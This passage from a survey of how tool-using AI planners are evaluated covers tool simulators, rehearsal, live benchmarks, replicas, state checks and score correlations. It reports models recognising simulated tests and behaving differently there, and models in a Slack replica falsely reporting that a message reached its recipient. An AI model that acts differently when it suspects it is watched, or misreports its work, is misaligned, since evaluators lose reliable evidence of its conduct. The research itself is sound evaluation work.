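All seven models were nearly perfect when the data stayed the same, and all did much worse when anything changed. Only DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell at every level. The other six did slightly or clearly better with 7–12 changes than with 3–6. Liu and colleagues found that the large updates models got right were repetitive. Blocking a holiday property for ten days, for example, adds ten entries that differ only in date, which is much easier than making five unrelated changes in different parts of the data.

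Results were similar on a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes. Accuracy was 53% to 81% with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five, then rose to between 6% and 24% with seven.

Reasoning before answering barely helped most models. On samples with at least one change, accuracy ranged from 10% to 23% without reasoning and from 19% to 24.7% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at about 22.7%.

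The scoring is stricter than evaluating planners requires. A prediction fails if a single value is wrong, and some values come from the computer's clock, which no model can predict. In one sample with five changes, Qwen3.5 found all five fields but missed a timestamp by about 34 seconds. Clock values appeared in 23–28% of the failed samples with three or more changes, so they can't account for most of those failures.

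In other ways, the test was easier than simulating an unbuilt tool. The simulators had the source code, which doesn't exist for an unbuilt tool, and each sample started from correct data, so errors couldn't accumulate. In the shop, Plan A makes two calls that change data. Even if each call changed only one field and the simulator predicted that change correctly 81% of the time, the best rate in the larger set, it would get both right in only about 66% of runs, assuming independent errors.

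These errors often don't appear in the messages the planner receives. On samples with five changes, GLM-5 predicted the tool's message correctly 90% of the time but the stored data only 2% of the time. An evaluator who checked the simulated database afterward might blame the planner for the simulator's errors.

A simulator can also reject a correct call. In one sample, the call adds three wildlife observations, and the real code accepts them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 treated valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid and rejected the observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. A planner that acted on these errors would try to fix a correct plan.

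Training helps with this task too, but less than with MirrorAPI. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 samples from other environments. It predicted the stored data correctly in 45.3% of all 400 samples, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. On samples with five or more changes, it did no better than the large models. Ordinary code easily tracks a database, which is the main argument for working replicas.

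### Gecko: rehearsing a plan before the real run

An imperfect simulator can still be useful if the planner only rehearses on it. Gecko, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, lets a planner try out its calls before it uses the real tools. For each call, Gecko does the following:

1. Ordinary code checks the tool's name and the arguments against the signature.
2. A language model checks whether the values make sense. For example, it should reject "Apple Inc." where the description asks for a stock ticker such as AAPL.
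3. A language model writes a response that fits the signature and the current state of the task.
4. A language model updates a short written summary of that state, such as "apples in cart: 2".

When the planner finishes, a judge model compares the summary with a checklist it made from the user's request. If something is missing, the planner gets the judge's comments and starts again from the original state. Once the summary passes, Gecko adds the rehearsed plan to the request as guidance, and the planner does the task with the real tools.

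Rehearsal improved every model that Zhang and colleagues tested. On version 3 of BFCL, GPT-4o rose from 76.9% to 84.6% and GPT-5.5 from 75.6% to 81.1%. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o rose from 54.2% to 60.7% and GPT-5.5 from 85.5% to 87.9%. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o with Gecko made only 6.7 real calls per task, compared with 16.2 for a method that refines its answer using the real tools. GPT-4o with Gecko used about three and a half times as many tokens as GPT-4o alone.

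These gains may come more from the judge's feedback than from the simulated responses. On the multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o scored 61% alone and 72% with Gecko. Without the judge's feedback, the score fell to 61.5%, although the planner still received simulated responses. Removing the judge also removes most of the second attempts, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the feedback from that of the simulated responses.

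In a more direct test, which used solutions that BFCL had already marked as right or wrong, simulated responses were nearly as informative as real ones. Gecko's judge recognized 96.7% of the correct solutions with responses from the real tools and 91.3% with simulated responses. It recognized 87.5% of the wrong solutions in both cases.

Simulated responses were not good enough for τ²-bench, where the right action depends on existing bookings and available flights that the simulator has no access to. Zhang and colleagues therefore executed the read-only tools, about half of the total, and simulated only those that change something. They recommend the same division for real deployments and don't present Gecko as a replacement for tools with hidden or fast-changing data.

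This division would suit the online shop. `find_orders` would return the customer's real orders, oldest first, while `cancel_order` and `refund` would be simulated. Gecko's summary could then record that Plan C had cancelled the oldest order, and the judge could flag this before any real order was cancelled. If `find_orders` were also simulated, the judge might have nothing to flag, because Gecko uses the same model as planner, simulator and judge, and all three could make the same assumption about the list's order.

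### Whether models can tell simulated responses from real ones

A planner that recognizes simulated responses may also behave differently from how it would with real tools. This matters most in staged dangerous situations, where a planner that suspects a test might take more care than usual.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues studied this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), using Petri, a program for testing models' behavior. In Petri, one model plays the user and invents the tool responses while another, the target, tries to do the task. The researchers then showed the target two transcripts, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the target couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the Petri transcript about half the time.

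To make the simulations more realistic, the simulating model wrote four versions of each step. A copy of the target model then criticized and compared them, and picked the one that looked most like real use.

| Target model | Petri transcript chosen, original | Petri transcript chosen, after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
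| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after refinement, all four models usually recognized the simulation. This doesn't contradict StableToolBench's test, in which people judged single responses rather than long transcripts. A Petri transcript also contains an invented user and often an unusual situation, either of which could reveal that it is simulated.

To reduce the effect of unusual situations, Ahlqvist and colleagues started some simulations with the first messages of 50 real programming sessions and compared each simulation with the original session. The models still recognized most simulations. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither refinement alone nor running the target inside real programming software raised the share of simulations chosen as more realistic above 20%.

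A model that can spot a simulation when asked may not suspect one during a task, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat their measure as closer to an upper limit on the models' awareness. Still, the target models behaved differently in the more realistic simulations. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt harmful requests but went along with them more often when they were part of routine work. Some of that change came from the requests becoming subtler. Refinement also moved the simulations away from the situations they were meant to test, most of all with GPT-5.5, so an evaluator who stages a rare failure has to check that it still happens in the more realistic version.

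## Executing every call on live services or working replicas

The most direct way to judge a planner is to run each call when the planner makes it, return the real response, and inspect the result at the end. This tests whether the planner adapts when a service does something unexpected, which other methods can only approximate.

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses a replica of a phone's functions. A user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The planner calls `send_message`, gets a connection error, and has to work out that it should call `set_cellular_service` and send the message again. In a harder version, the phone is also in low battery mode, which blocks the cellular setting, so the planner has to turn that mode off before turning on cellular service. The user mentions neither setting, and Lu and colleagues point out that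 a planner can discover such dependencies only by trial and error.

Nothing prompts a blind planner to turn on the cellular service, and a pseudo-function for `send_message` would report success even with the service off. Ordinary code returns an error every time, while a language-model simulator might return one if it kept track of the phone's settings.

### Live services and the decay of ToolBench

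ToolBench tried to execute every call on live services, using more than 16,000 public web APIs. By early 2024, many of them had stopped responding properly. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the API was unavailable, but some failed because ToolBench's access key didn't authorize them or because of the way ToolBench had processed the APIs' documentation. Other researchers have since described the remaining 55.6% as no longer available, which slightly overstates how many were unavailable.

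Guo and colleagues also repeated ToolBench's published tests for four combinations of model and planning method, and all four had lower pass rates than those published. The APIs may not explain the whole decline, because ToolBench's language-model judge was also inconsistent. In three runs of the same tree-search planner on the same 200 tasks, the pass rates were 50.5%, 46.5% and 55%.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of the services by switching off 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked. Any call to those tools returned a message saying that the API had found nothing useful. They scored the answers with a more consistent judge and a fixed set of solvable tasks. Scores fell considerably as more tools went down, though the planners hadn't changed. A live test therefore partly measures how many services are working that day. Testing two planners in the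 same week makes the comparison fairer, but nobody can recreate that week's conditions for a planner released a year later. StableToolBench's simulator was meant to solve this problem.

Later live benchmarks choose their services more carefully. For *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started with 5,588 server configurations from an online marketplace. They removed every server that needed an access key, discarded poor implementations, and packaged the remaining 70 servers, with 527 tools, so that other researchers could install the same set. This keeps the software stable, but the news, prices and weather reports that the tools fetch still change.

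Mo and colleagues use a language model to judge whether the planner completed each of 95 everyday tasks, because the right answers keep changing. They report its agreement with human judges as 81.05% in one place and 78.95% in another, so it disagrees with people about one time in five. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 78.95% of the tasks, while most of the other 11 models solved between 30% and 50%. The judge is probably accurate enough to detect a gap that large, but not to rank models that score a few points apart. Removing servers that need keys also removes many private accounts, where a planner's mistakes would matter most.

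Some live benchmarks add measures that don't need a judge. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) connects planners to 28 live servers with 250 tools, and its judge-free measures include the share of calls that return a valid result without an error. This measure is objective, but both outages and badly formed calls lower it.

### How a state check works

A working replica avoids the problem of changing services and the risk of harm to outside systems. The evaluator can reset the replica's database before each test and compare it afterward with the state a correct run should leave.

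*τ-bench* (2024) made this kind of state check popular, with tasks from an online shop and an airline. A test has four steps:

1. The evaluator loads a database with known contents. The planner can read or change it only by calling functions.
2. GPT-4 plays a customer, following instructions that the planner doesn't receive. The planner talks to the customer and calls functions until the conversation ends.
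3. A program compares the final database with the one that the recorded correct changes would produce.
4. If the customer also asked for information, the program checks that the planner's messages contain it.

In one task, the only permitted change is to return one particular item from one order and refund it to a specified credit card. The planner's messages must also contain the amounts "54.04" and "41.64". The planner may look up any information along the way. As *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains, many sequences of calls can be correct, as long as they lead to the target state. UI-TAU Bench, which *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduced in October 2026, still requires an exact match with the target database in tasks where the planner builds a form for the user to fill in.

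Suppose a replica of the online shop contains three orders for our customer: A15 from January, A16 from February and A17 from March. Like the real shop, it lists the oldest first. In the target state, A17 is cancelled and refunded, and the other two are unchanged.

| Plan | What changes in the database | State check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A17 cancelled and refunded | pass |
| Plan B | A17 cancelled and refunded | pass |
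| Plan C | A15 cancelled and refunded | fail |
| Plan A without the refund | A17 cancelled only | fail |
| Plan A with the refund first | A17 cancelled and refunded, if the shop allows this order | pass, if allowed |

Comparison with the reference plan gave Plan C a perfect score and marked Plan B down. The state check scores both correctly, but only because the test data expose Plan C's error. Plan C would pass if the database held only one order or if the replica listed the newest order first.

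The target state can also be wrong. An evaluator might produce it by running the reference plan on a copy of the database. If `find_orders` returned only the first page of the customer's orders, Plan A's wrong cancellation would become the target, and Plan B would fail for cancelling the right order. The evaluator can prevent this by writing the target state by hand, or at least reading it before use.

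A state check can also reward a planner for doing nothing. If the right response to a request is to refuse it, a planner that never calls a function passes because the database should stay unchanged. An evaluator needs enough tasks that require changing the database to distinguish a planner that refuses only when it should from one that never acts.

### Milestones and minefields

Comparing final states ignores how the planner reached them. *A Matter of TASTE* mentions that such a comparison overlooks efficiency and conversation quality. A planner could cancel the wrong order, notice, restore it and then cancel the right one. The database might end up correct, although the customer had received a confusing email about the first cancellation.

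Lu and colleagues check events during the run as well as the state. They write down "milestones" that must occur and "minefields" that must not. The text-message task has four milestones:

1. The phone's cellular service is on.
2. The planner has searched the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
3. The planner has called `send_message` with the right arguments, after both of these.
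4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text.

The scoring program gives each milestone a similarity between 0 and 1. It looks for the assignment of milestones to moments in the conversation that gives the highest average while respecting the required order. If *M*⁺ is this average and *M*⁻ is the corresponding score for the minefields, the final score is

*M*⁺ if *M*⁻ = 0, and 0 otherwise.

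A planner that fully meets two of the four milestones and completely misses the other two scores 0.5. A planner that hits a minefield scores 0, whatever else it did. In one task, the planner needs the current time to work out how long ago something happened, but the evaluator has removed the tool that supplies it. GPT-4 hit a minefield in this task by making up a time and using it to calculate the difference.

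*τ-bench* allows any lookups and compares only the results, so Lu and colleagues aren't quite right to criticize it for requiring the planner to match one predetermined sequence of actions. Milestones give more detail about where a run went wrong, but someone has to write them for every task, and two experts had to prepare 1,032 scenarios for ToolSandbox.

Both benchmarks run real code for the tools but use a language model to play the customer. In ToolSandbox, the simulated user invented facts or ignored its instructions in about 8% of conversations, even after Lu and colleagues had improved its prompt. The rate was similar for all three planners they checked, so these errors shouldn't affect comparisons much, but they do make the absolute scores less certain.

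### Checking a replica against recorded exchanges

If a replica behaves differently from the real service, a state check can pass a plan that would fail in practice. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested for such differences when they built replicas of Gmail, Slack, and Google Calendar, Docs and Drive for *ClawsBench*. They recorded 169 requests and responses from real accounts and compared the responses with the replicas' at every level of nesting, checking field names, value types, the form of empty lists and the side effects of changes. They also wrote 328 automatic tests to keep the replicas consistent with the real services.

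The comparison exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug, all of which they fixed before testing any planners. The most common was that a replica returned a complete record after a change, where the real service returned only a few fields. Others were:

- including an empty field that the real service leaves out
- returning an empty list in the wrong form
- storing a fixed value where the real service calculates a new one
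- changing the wrong things as a side effect of an action

The first two matter because a plan that reads a field present only in the replica would pass the test and fail in real use. Li and colleagues also recorded 65 surprising details of the real services' behavior. The people who made these errors were trying to copy well-documented services accurately, so an unchecked replica probably contains many more.

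The replicas still differ from the real services. The Slack replica implements 45 of the real service's 83 methods, and none of the five replicas imitates rate limits, delays or several people working at once. The comparison, as described, also doesn't cover the order of items in a list. A replica of the online shop could therefore list its newest order first and still pass the comparison, and Plan C would pass on that replica.

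The replicas displayed a warning that distinguished them from live services, "Authentication is disabled", and GPT-5.4 took it as a reason to stop in 39 runs across 21 tasks. GPT-5.4 carried on despite the same warning when it ran inside a different agent program. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether simpler replicas would have produced different scores, so the benefit of this checking is plausible but unmeasured.

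In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much recordings help in building replicas of personal applications such as Lark, a Chinese workplace platform. People wrote valid calls to the real tools, and a language model altered them to make invalid ones, with missing fields, wrong types, values out of range or contradictory arguments. A language model then used the recorded responses to these calls to write a Python program imitating each tool. Wang and colleagues compared these programs with ones that a model had written from the documentation alone.

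The test used 50 real exchanges with 14 Lark tools. Half of the calls had succeeded and half had failed. Before each call, the researchers rebuilt the data that the real tool had when it was originally called, so the replica wouldn't fail just because a user or event was missing.

| | Documentation only | Recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Invalid calls rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
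| Overall agreement with the real tools | 58% | 94% |

The documentation was of little use for predicting which calls would succeed, since a coin toss would agree with the real tools about half the time. It led the model to invent restrictions that the real tools don't have. With 50 exchanges, the 95% confidence interval for the better method runs from roughly 84% to 98%. The figure applies to single calls with correct starting data, and errors could accumulate over a longer task. It would also be too high if any of the 50 exchanges had been among the recordings used to write the programs.

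Both projects needed access to the real services at least once, so the method can't be used for functions that don't exist yet. But the owner of a private service could make the recordings and give outsiders the replica without the real data.

### Whole plans compared with step-by-step planning

In an early test, planners did worse when they wrote one step at a time and received feedback after each than when they wrote the whole plan at once. *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten language models on 882 tasks that combined text, images and sound. A typical task was to identify the clothing in a photograph and then look it up on Wikipedia. All 33 tools worked, so the planners could receive feedback during planning.

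The table shows how closely the plans matched the reference plans when the only feedback was whether the software could parse the planner's output. Link F1 and edit distance are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Link F1, step by step | Link F1, whole plan | Edit distance, step by step | Edit distance, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5.7 | 23.3 | 72.8 | 47.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 15.4 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
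| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.4 | 69.5 | 51.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 41.4 | 55.0 | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 14.3 | 11.0 |

Planning the whole task at once worked better than planning step by step for every model, but the advantage was much smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The step-by-step results were poor partly because models often stopped as soon as they received a message that a step had succeeded, even if the task was unfinished. Stopping early is a weakness of those models more than of step-by-step planning.

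Ma and colleagues then tested three kinds of feedback on whole plans. Parsing feedback indicates whether the planner's output is in a readable format. Verification feedback comes from a program that checks whether each tool exists, can follow the previous one and has the right argument names. Execution feedback is the tools' real outputs and error messages. The next table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding either verification or execution feedback to parsing feedback alone.

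| Model | Tool F1, parsing only | With verification | With execution | Plans that run, parsing only | With verification | With execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 42.3 | −3.5 | −2.8 | 38.1 | +29.9 | +33.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 54.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 31.5 | +39.8 | +23.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.5 | −0.7 | −2.8 | 89.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 88.5 | −0.6 | +0.3 | 97.7 | +1.1 | −1.3 |
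| GPT-4o | 89.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 96.4 | +2.6 | −0.5 |

Feedback helped the weaker models write plans that ran without an error, but it did little to help any of these models choose the right tools. Some models replaced a correct tool while trying to fix something else. Verification, which needs no working tools, was about as useful as execution. Its messages identified the exact mistake, while error messages from execution were often vague.

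This is encouraging for evaluation without execution, but real responses had little chance to affect the results on these tasks. Each task needed at most three tools in a fixed sequence, and Ma and colleagues note that they left out tasks in which the next step depends on an earlier result. They also scored plans mainly against a reference plan, so a planner could lose points for changing course after reading a result.

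Most models chose tools about as well in Python as in JSON, but their Python plans failed to run much more often, commonly because they misread the output of an earlier tool. This result is less encouraging for planners like TOPGUN, which write their plans as programs.

Otani and colleagues' newer comparison also found no clear accuracy advantage for working step by step, but the advance planner it tested could replan after a failure. A planner may not need to read every response as long as it can react to failures.

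### PlanBench-XL and tools that fail

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests that ability directly. It has 327 retail tasks, and its 1,665 tools are too many to give the planner at once. At each turn, for up to 100 turns, the planner can search for tools, call one it has found or give its final answer. A search returns up to 30 tools. Every task needs at least five different calls. The tools are working code that looks up values in a database, and the values are too arbitrary for a planner to guess.

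| Model | Correct answers | Average turns | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 19.6 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 31.4 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 57.9 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 22.9 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 19.1 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% | 10.8 | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 12.0 | 10.1% |

Three smaller models scored below 1%. GPT-5.4 got almost half of the tasks wrong although only 6.3% of its calls were invalid, so its main problem was making valid calls that didn't lead to the answer. These results are from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

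In the benchmark's second mode, some useful tools fail. When a search would return one of them, the planner gets a substitute that does one of three things:

- It returns an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable".
- It returns a wrong value without any error, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- It performs a related but different function, such as looking up the order's status instead of the refund's.

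At least one route to the answer always remains. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

Silent wrong values hurt all four models the most in this part of the study. After a silent failure, the models passed the wrong value to a later call in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B), but they never passed on an explicit error message this way. They were much better at avoiding tools with the wrong function, which they could recognize from the name and description without running them. Such tools made up at most 3% of the substitutes they called.

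Planners could still fail to recover from a mistake when they received responses to their calls. Even with no tools sabotaged, 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures were runs in which it made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. For 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs across the four models, the planner had already found a tool that would have helped. Telling planners to keep going after a wrong answer improved most scores by less than five points. GPT-5.4 often gave up, although it had been told that every task had a solution.

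These failures are artificial, and all the tasks come from retail. The tools only look things up, so the benchmark doesn't show what damage a planner's mistakes could do. Still, the two modes separate two abilities well. In the ordinary mode, a blind planner could in principle build a correct chain of calls, because each tool's description states its inputs and outputs. But a blind planner has no way to detect that a tool has started returning "tuna".

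### Abilities that disappear without responses

A test without responses can still show whether a planner chooses suitable tools, names the arguments correctly and connects the calls sensibly. It can also show some contingency planning. For example, if a program contains the line `if not refund(order.id)`, followed by a message to the customer, that is good evidence that the planner considered a failed refund. But the test can't show how the planner would handle a problem it hadn't considered.

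In ClawsBench's replica of Slack, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 tried to post to a channel and received the error `channel_not_found`. They then sent the message to Slackbot, an automated account, and reported that it had reached the intended person. Their original plan may have been reasonable, and the failure began only after the error. Li and colleagues also give planners written rules, based on a pilot study with a smaller model, that describe stopping after the first few items as the most common failure. A planner that sees no responses can write a loop that fetches every page of a list, but evaluators can test whether it notices an unexpected second page only by giving it a response.

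Planners also need responses to find information that the user left out. In one MCP-Persona task, the user asks the planner to tell a supervisor, Song Ke, about an illness and request leave, without saying which messaging service to use. The planner should find Song Ke on Lark, but one planner instead sent the message through WeCom to a recipient it had made up. Searching first would have been sensible, but a test that never returns anything gives no credit for it. Even with responses, the best of the 13 models in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed only 41.5% of the steps that the researchers checked by execution.

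Withholding responses can also make a planner look worse than it is. A gray-box planner that started with Plan C's assumption could correct it after reading the dates, but a blind test would record only the wrong assumption.

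## Whether scores without execution predict success with execution

An evaluator who scores plans without running them usually wants to know how well the plans would work with real functions. If the scores predict this well, a company can choose a planner before giving anyone access to its systems. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these scores, partly because a score can predict two different things.

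### Agreement about plans and agreement about models

Per-plan agreement means that a plan that passes evaluation without execution also succeeds when it runs. Per-model agreement means that evaluations with and without execution rank planners in the same order. A company about to run a particular plan on its live database needs per-plan agreement, while per-model agreement is enough for a buyer comparing planners.

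Suppose that a planner writes 200 plans. An evaluator compares each one with a reference plan, then runs it on a working replica and checks the database. The numbers here are invented:

| | Succeeds when run | Fails when run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes on paper** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **Fails on paper** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Total** | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The 20 false passes are plans like Plan C from the online shop, which matches the reference but cancels the wrong order. The 30 false failures are plans like Plan B, which completes the task in a different way from the reference. The tests agree on 150 of the 200 plans, or 75%. A test that passed every plan would agree with execution on 65%, because 130 plans succeed when run. Of the 120 plans that pass the test without execution, one in six fails when run.

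Now add two weaker planners, also invented, with the same numbers of false passes and false failures:

| Planner | Pass both | False passes | False failures | Fail both | Score on paper | Score when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 90 | 40% | 45% |

The tests with and without execution rank the planners identically and show the same gaps between them, although a quarter of the verdicts on individual plans are wrong. These errors affect every planner equally, so they cancel out when the planners are compared.

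A test that doesn't execute plans can agree with execution on almost every plan and still rank two closely matched planners in the wrong order. For example, if one planner has 100 correct passes and 3 false passes, and another has 100 correct passes and 3 false failures, the test agrees with execution on 98.5% of each planner's plans. But the first planner leads by 103 passes to 100 on the test and trails by 100 to 103 when the plans are executed.

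### BFCL's paired scores

BFCL once scored models both ways. As *APIGen* (2024) describes, some of its categories used AST matching, while others ran the generated calls. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM*, their report on the GLM-4 models, published both scores for seven models:

| Model | AST matching | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| GLM-4-Air | 84.3% | 85.9% |
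| GLM-4 | 82.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 80.3% | 84.4% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 62.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 59.3% | 70.0% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.88, but it comes almost entirely from the two weak models at the bottom. Among the other five, the correlation is −0.13, and 5 of the 10 pairs of models rank in opposite order on the two tests. GPT-4o is first of the five on AST matching and fourth on execution. AST matching scores could therefore help a buyer rule out a poor model but not choose among good ones. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation is wide, from roughly 0.39 to 0.98.

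The two groups of categories also contained different questions. *Hephaestus* (2025) lists Java and JavaScript questions only under AST matching, and questions about web services only under execution. A model that is good at Java but poor at web requests would get different scores even if both methods graded perfectly. *Hephaestus* reports that further training on agent tasks raised scores less under execution than under AST matching. Its 8-billion-parameter base model scored 15.4% on AST matching and 2.2% on execution, compared with 0.9% and 0.4% for LLaMA-3-8B. Scores so close to zero are weak evidence in either direction.

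The advantage that Patil and colleagues claim for AST matching in their abstract is scale, which is no evidence that its scores predict execution.

The executable single-turn categories no longer count toward BFCL's overall score. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the scores of Grok 4.1 Fast on the leaderboard of April 2026. The model got 82.50% on web search, 53.98% on memory, 58.87% on multi-turn conversations, 88.27% on non-live AST matching, 78.46% on live questions and 79.43% on requests with no suitable function. With version 4's published weights, these make

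0.4 × (82.50 + 53.98)/2 + 0.3 × 58.87 + 0.1 × (88.27 + 78.46 + 79.43) = 69.57

This is exactly the model's overall score, so executable single-turn categories contribute nothing to it, probably because such tests take effort to keep running. According to NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, the executable categories require API keys, and NVIDIA's software offers AST-only versions of the benchmark. Inspect Evals still supported one executable category in February 2026. BFCL still runs calls in its multi-turn and agentic tasks, but it has no matching AST questions to compare them with.

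### Right tools and right answers

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) grades both the calls and the final answer for each request, which avoids the problem of different questions. It has 5,670 requests and 1,228 tools from the RapidAPI marketplace, and it includes only tools that the researchers had run successfully. Some requests need several independent calls, and others need a chain in which each call uses an earlier result. Requests with independent calls come in simple and hard versions. The simple version might ask for hotels sorted by review score, while the hard version asks for "hotels with good record".

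An exact match in this benchmark means that the planner called exactly the recorded tools, whatever the arguments. A language-model judge compares the final answer with the recorded one. The correlations in this table come from the published scores of ten models:

| Requests | Exact matches | Correct answers | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent calls, simple | 65–85% | 71–91% | 0.97 |
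| Independent calls, hard | 14–45% | 25–52% | 0.85 |
| Chains of calls | 54–83% | 57–85% | 0.93 |

This is the best evidence here that models' scores without execution agree with their success with execution. Models that chose the right tools generally also gave the right answers, though the link was weakest on the hard requests. On those, Gemini 2.5 Flash had more exact matches than GPT-5 mini (21.6% vs. 15.5%) but fewer correct answers (26.3% vs. 38.0%).

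The same scores only loosely limit how often the two measures agree on individual plans. On chains of calls, o4-mini had 78.9% exact matches and 76.1% correct answers. The two measures must therefore have disagreed on at least 2.8% of requests, and could have disagreed on as many as 45% if all the wrong answers came from runs with the right tools. Narrowing this range would require a two-by-two table of exact matches against correct answers for each model.

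The minimum is more informative for GPT-5 mini on the hard requests, where at least 22.5% of its runs ended in a correct answer without an exact match. Some of these runs may have used a different set of suitable tools or made one unnecessary call, which would make them false failures. In others, the model may have called the wrong tools and then answered from its own knowledge, as in earlier findings that He and colleagues cite. Those plans should fail the paper test even though the answers were correct.

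### Scores that move in different directions

Developers often use a test to decide whether a change has improved a planner. For this purpose, scores obtained without executing the plans should rise and fall with success in execution.

*When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) compares four pairs of models before and after fine-tuning on customer-support conversations. In the offline test, each model predicted the next action from a correct record of what had happened so far. Fine-tuning clearly improved these predictions. But when the models had to continue from their own earlier actions, none completed any workflow that required a tool.

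A planner that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete only 35% of ten-step tasks if every error were fatal. The offline test doesn't measure this compounding because it restores the correct history before each step. The workflow test was probably harsher than real use, however, because it accepted only the exact reference calls and used fixed user messages. It also covered only one company's support domain.

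In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, AST matching on BFCL revealed a problem that the executed test missed. A small model fine-tuned on a mixture that included public tool-use data got near-perfect results on executed tasks with familiar tools, but its score on BFCL's non-live questions fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The public data contained many stock refusals, which had taught the model not to call tools. Removing them raised the score to 84.8%. AST matching revealed the problem because BFCL contained many unfamiliar tools, so the choice of tasks can matter more than whether the calls are executed.

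*Notation Matters* tested Mistral-Small-24B with tool descriptions in TOON, a compact alternative to the usual JSON format. Switching from JSON to TOON lowered accuracy from 89% to 53% on BFCL's non-live questions but raised it by 13 points on *MCPToolBench++* (2025), which bases its pass rate on the results of running the calls. A developer who looked only at BFCL would have rejected a format that helped on the other benchmark. The benchmarks also use different tools and questions, so the method of grading may not explain the difference.

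Checks on single calls have some predictive value. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors. Some of those errors were invented tool names, which an evaluator can detect without running anything. But avoiding tool-call errors doesn't guarantee success. *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office email, reports that only 20.9% to 33.5% of scenarios passed and contrasts this with the success rate of individual API calls.

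### The Agent Planning Benchmark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested whether feedback on written plans improves what happens when a planner carries them out. Their benchmark, APB, has 4,209 cases from 22 domains:

- 1,109 cases ask for a complete plan.
- 900 give a recorded history and ask for the next one to three actions.
- 1,500 add irrelevant tools that resemble the useful ones.
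- 300 replace a tool's result with an error and offer a substitute tool.
- 400 have no solution, so the planner should decline.

For complete plans, a language-model judge decides whether the plan is sound and executable and fully satisfies the request. It also grades each plan from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a plan that nearly works scores higher than one that is far from working. It labels six kinds of error, such as a broken constraint or a missing prerequisite. The judge has a reference plan, but its instructions allow other workable plans, so Plan B could pass.

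Of the twelve models tested, GPT-5 scored highest on complete plans, with 74.5% correct, and InternVL3.5-30B-A3B scored lowest, with 8.4%. Irrelevant tools lowered accuracy much more on complete plans than on next steps. On matched cases, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on complete plans but only from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps.

Sun and colleagues then had three models carry out 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench. Each model worked once without a plan, once with its own plan and once with a revised plan. For the revision, Gemini 3 Pro graded the first plan and explained its errors, and the model rewrote the plan. The executed scores in the table range from 0 to 100 and measure similarity to the required milestones on ToolSandbox and average reward on τ²-bench.

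| Benchmark | Model | First plans judged correct | Revised plans judged correct | Executed, no plan | Executed, first plan | Executed, revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
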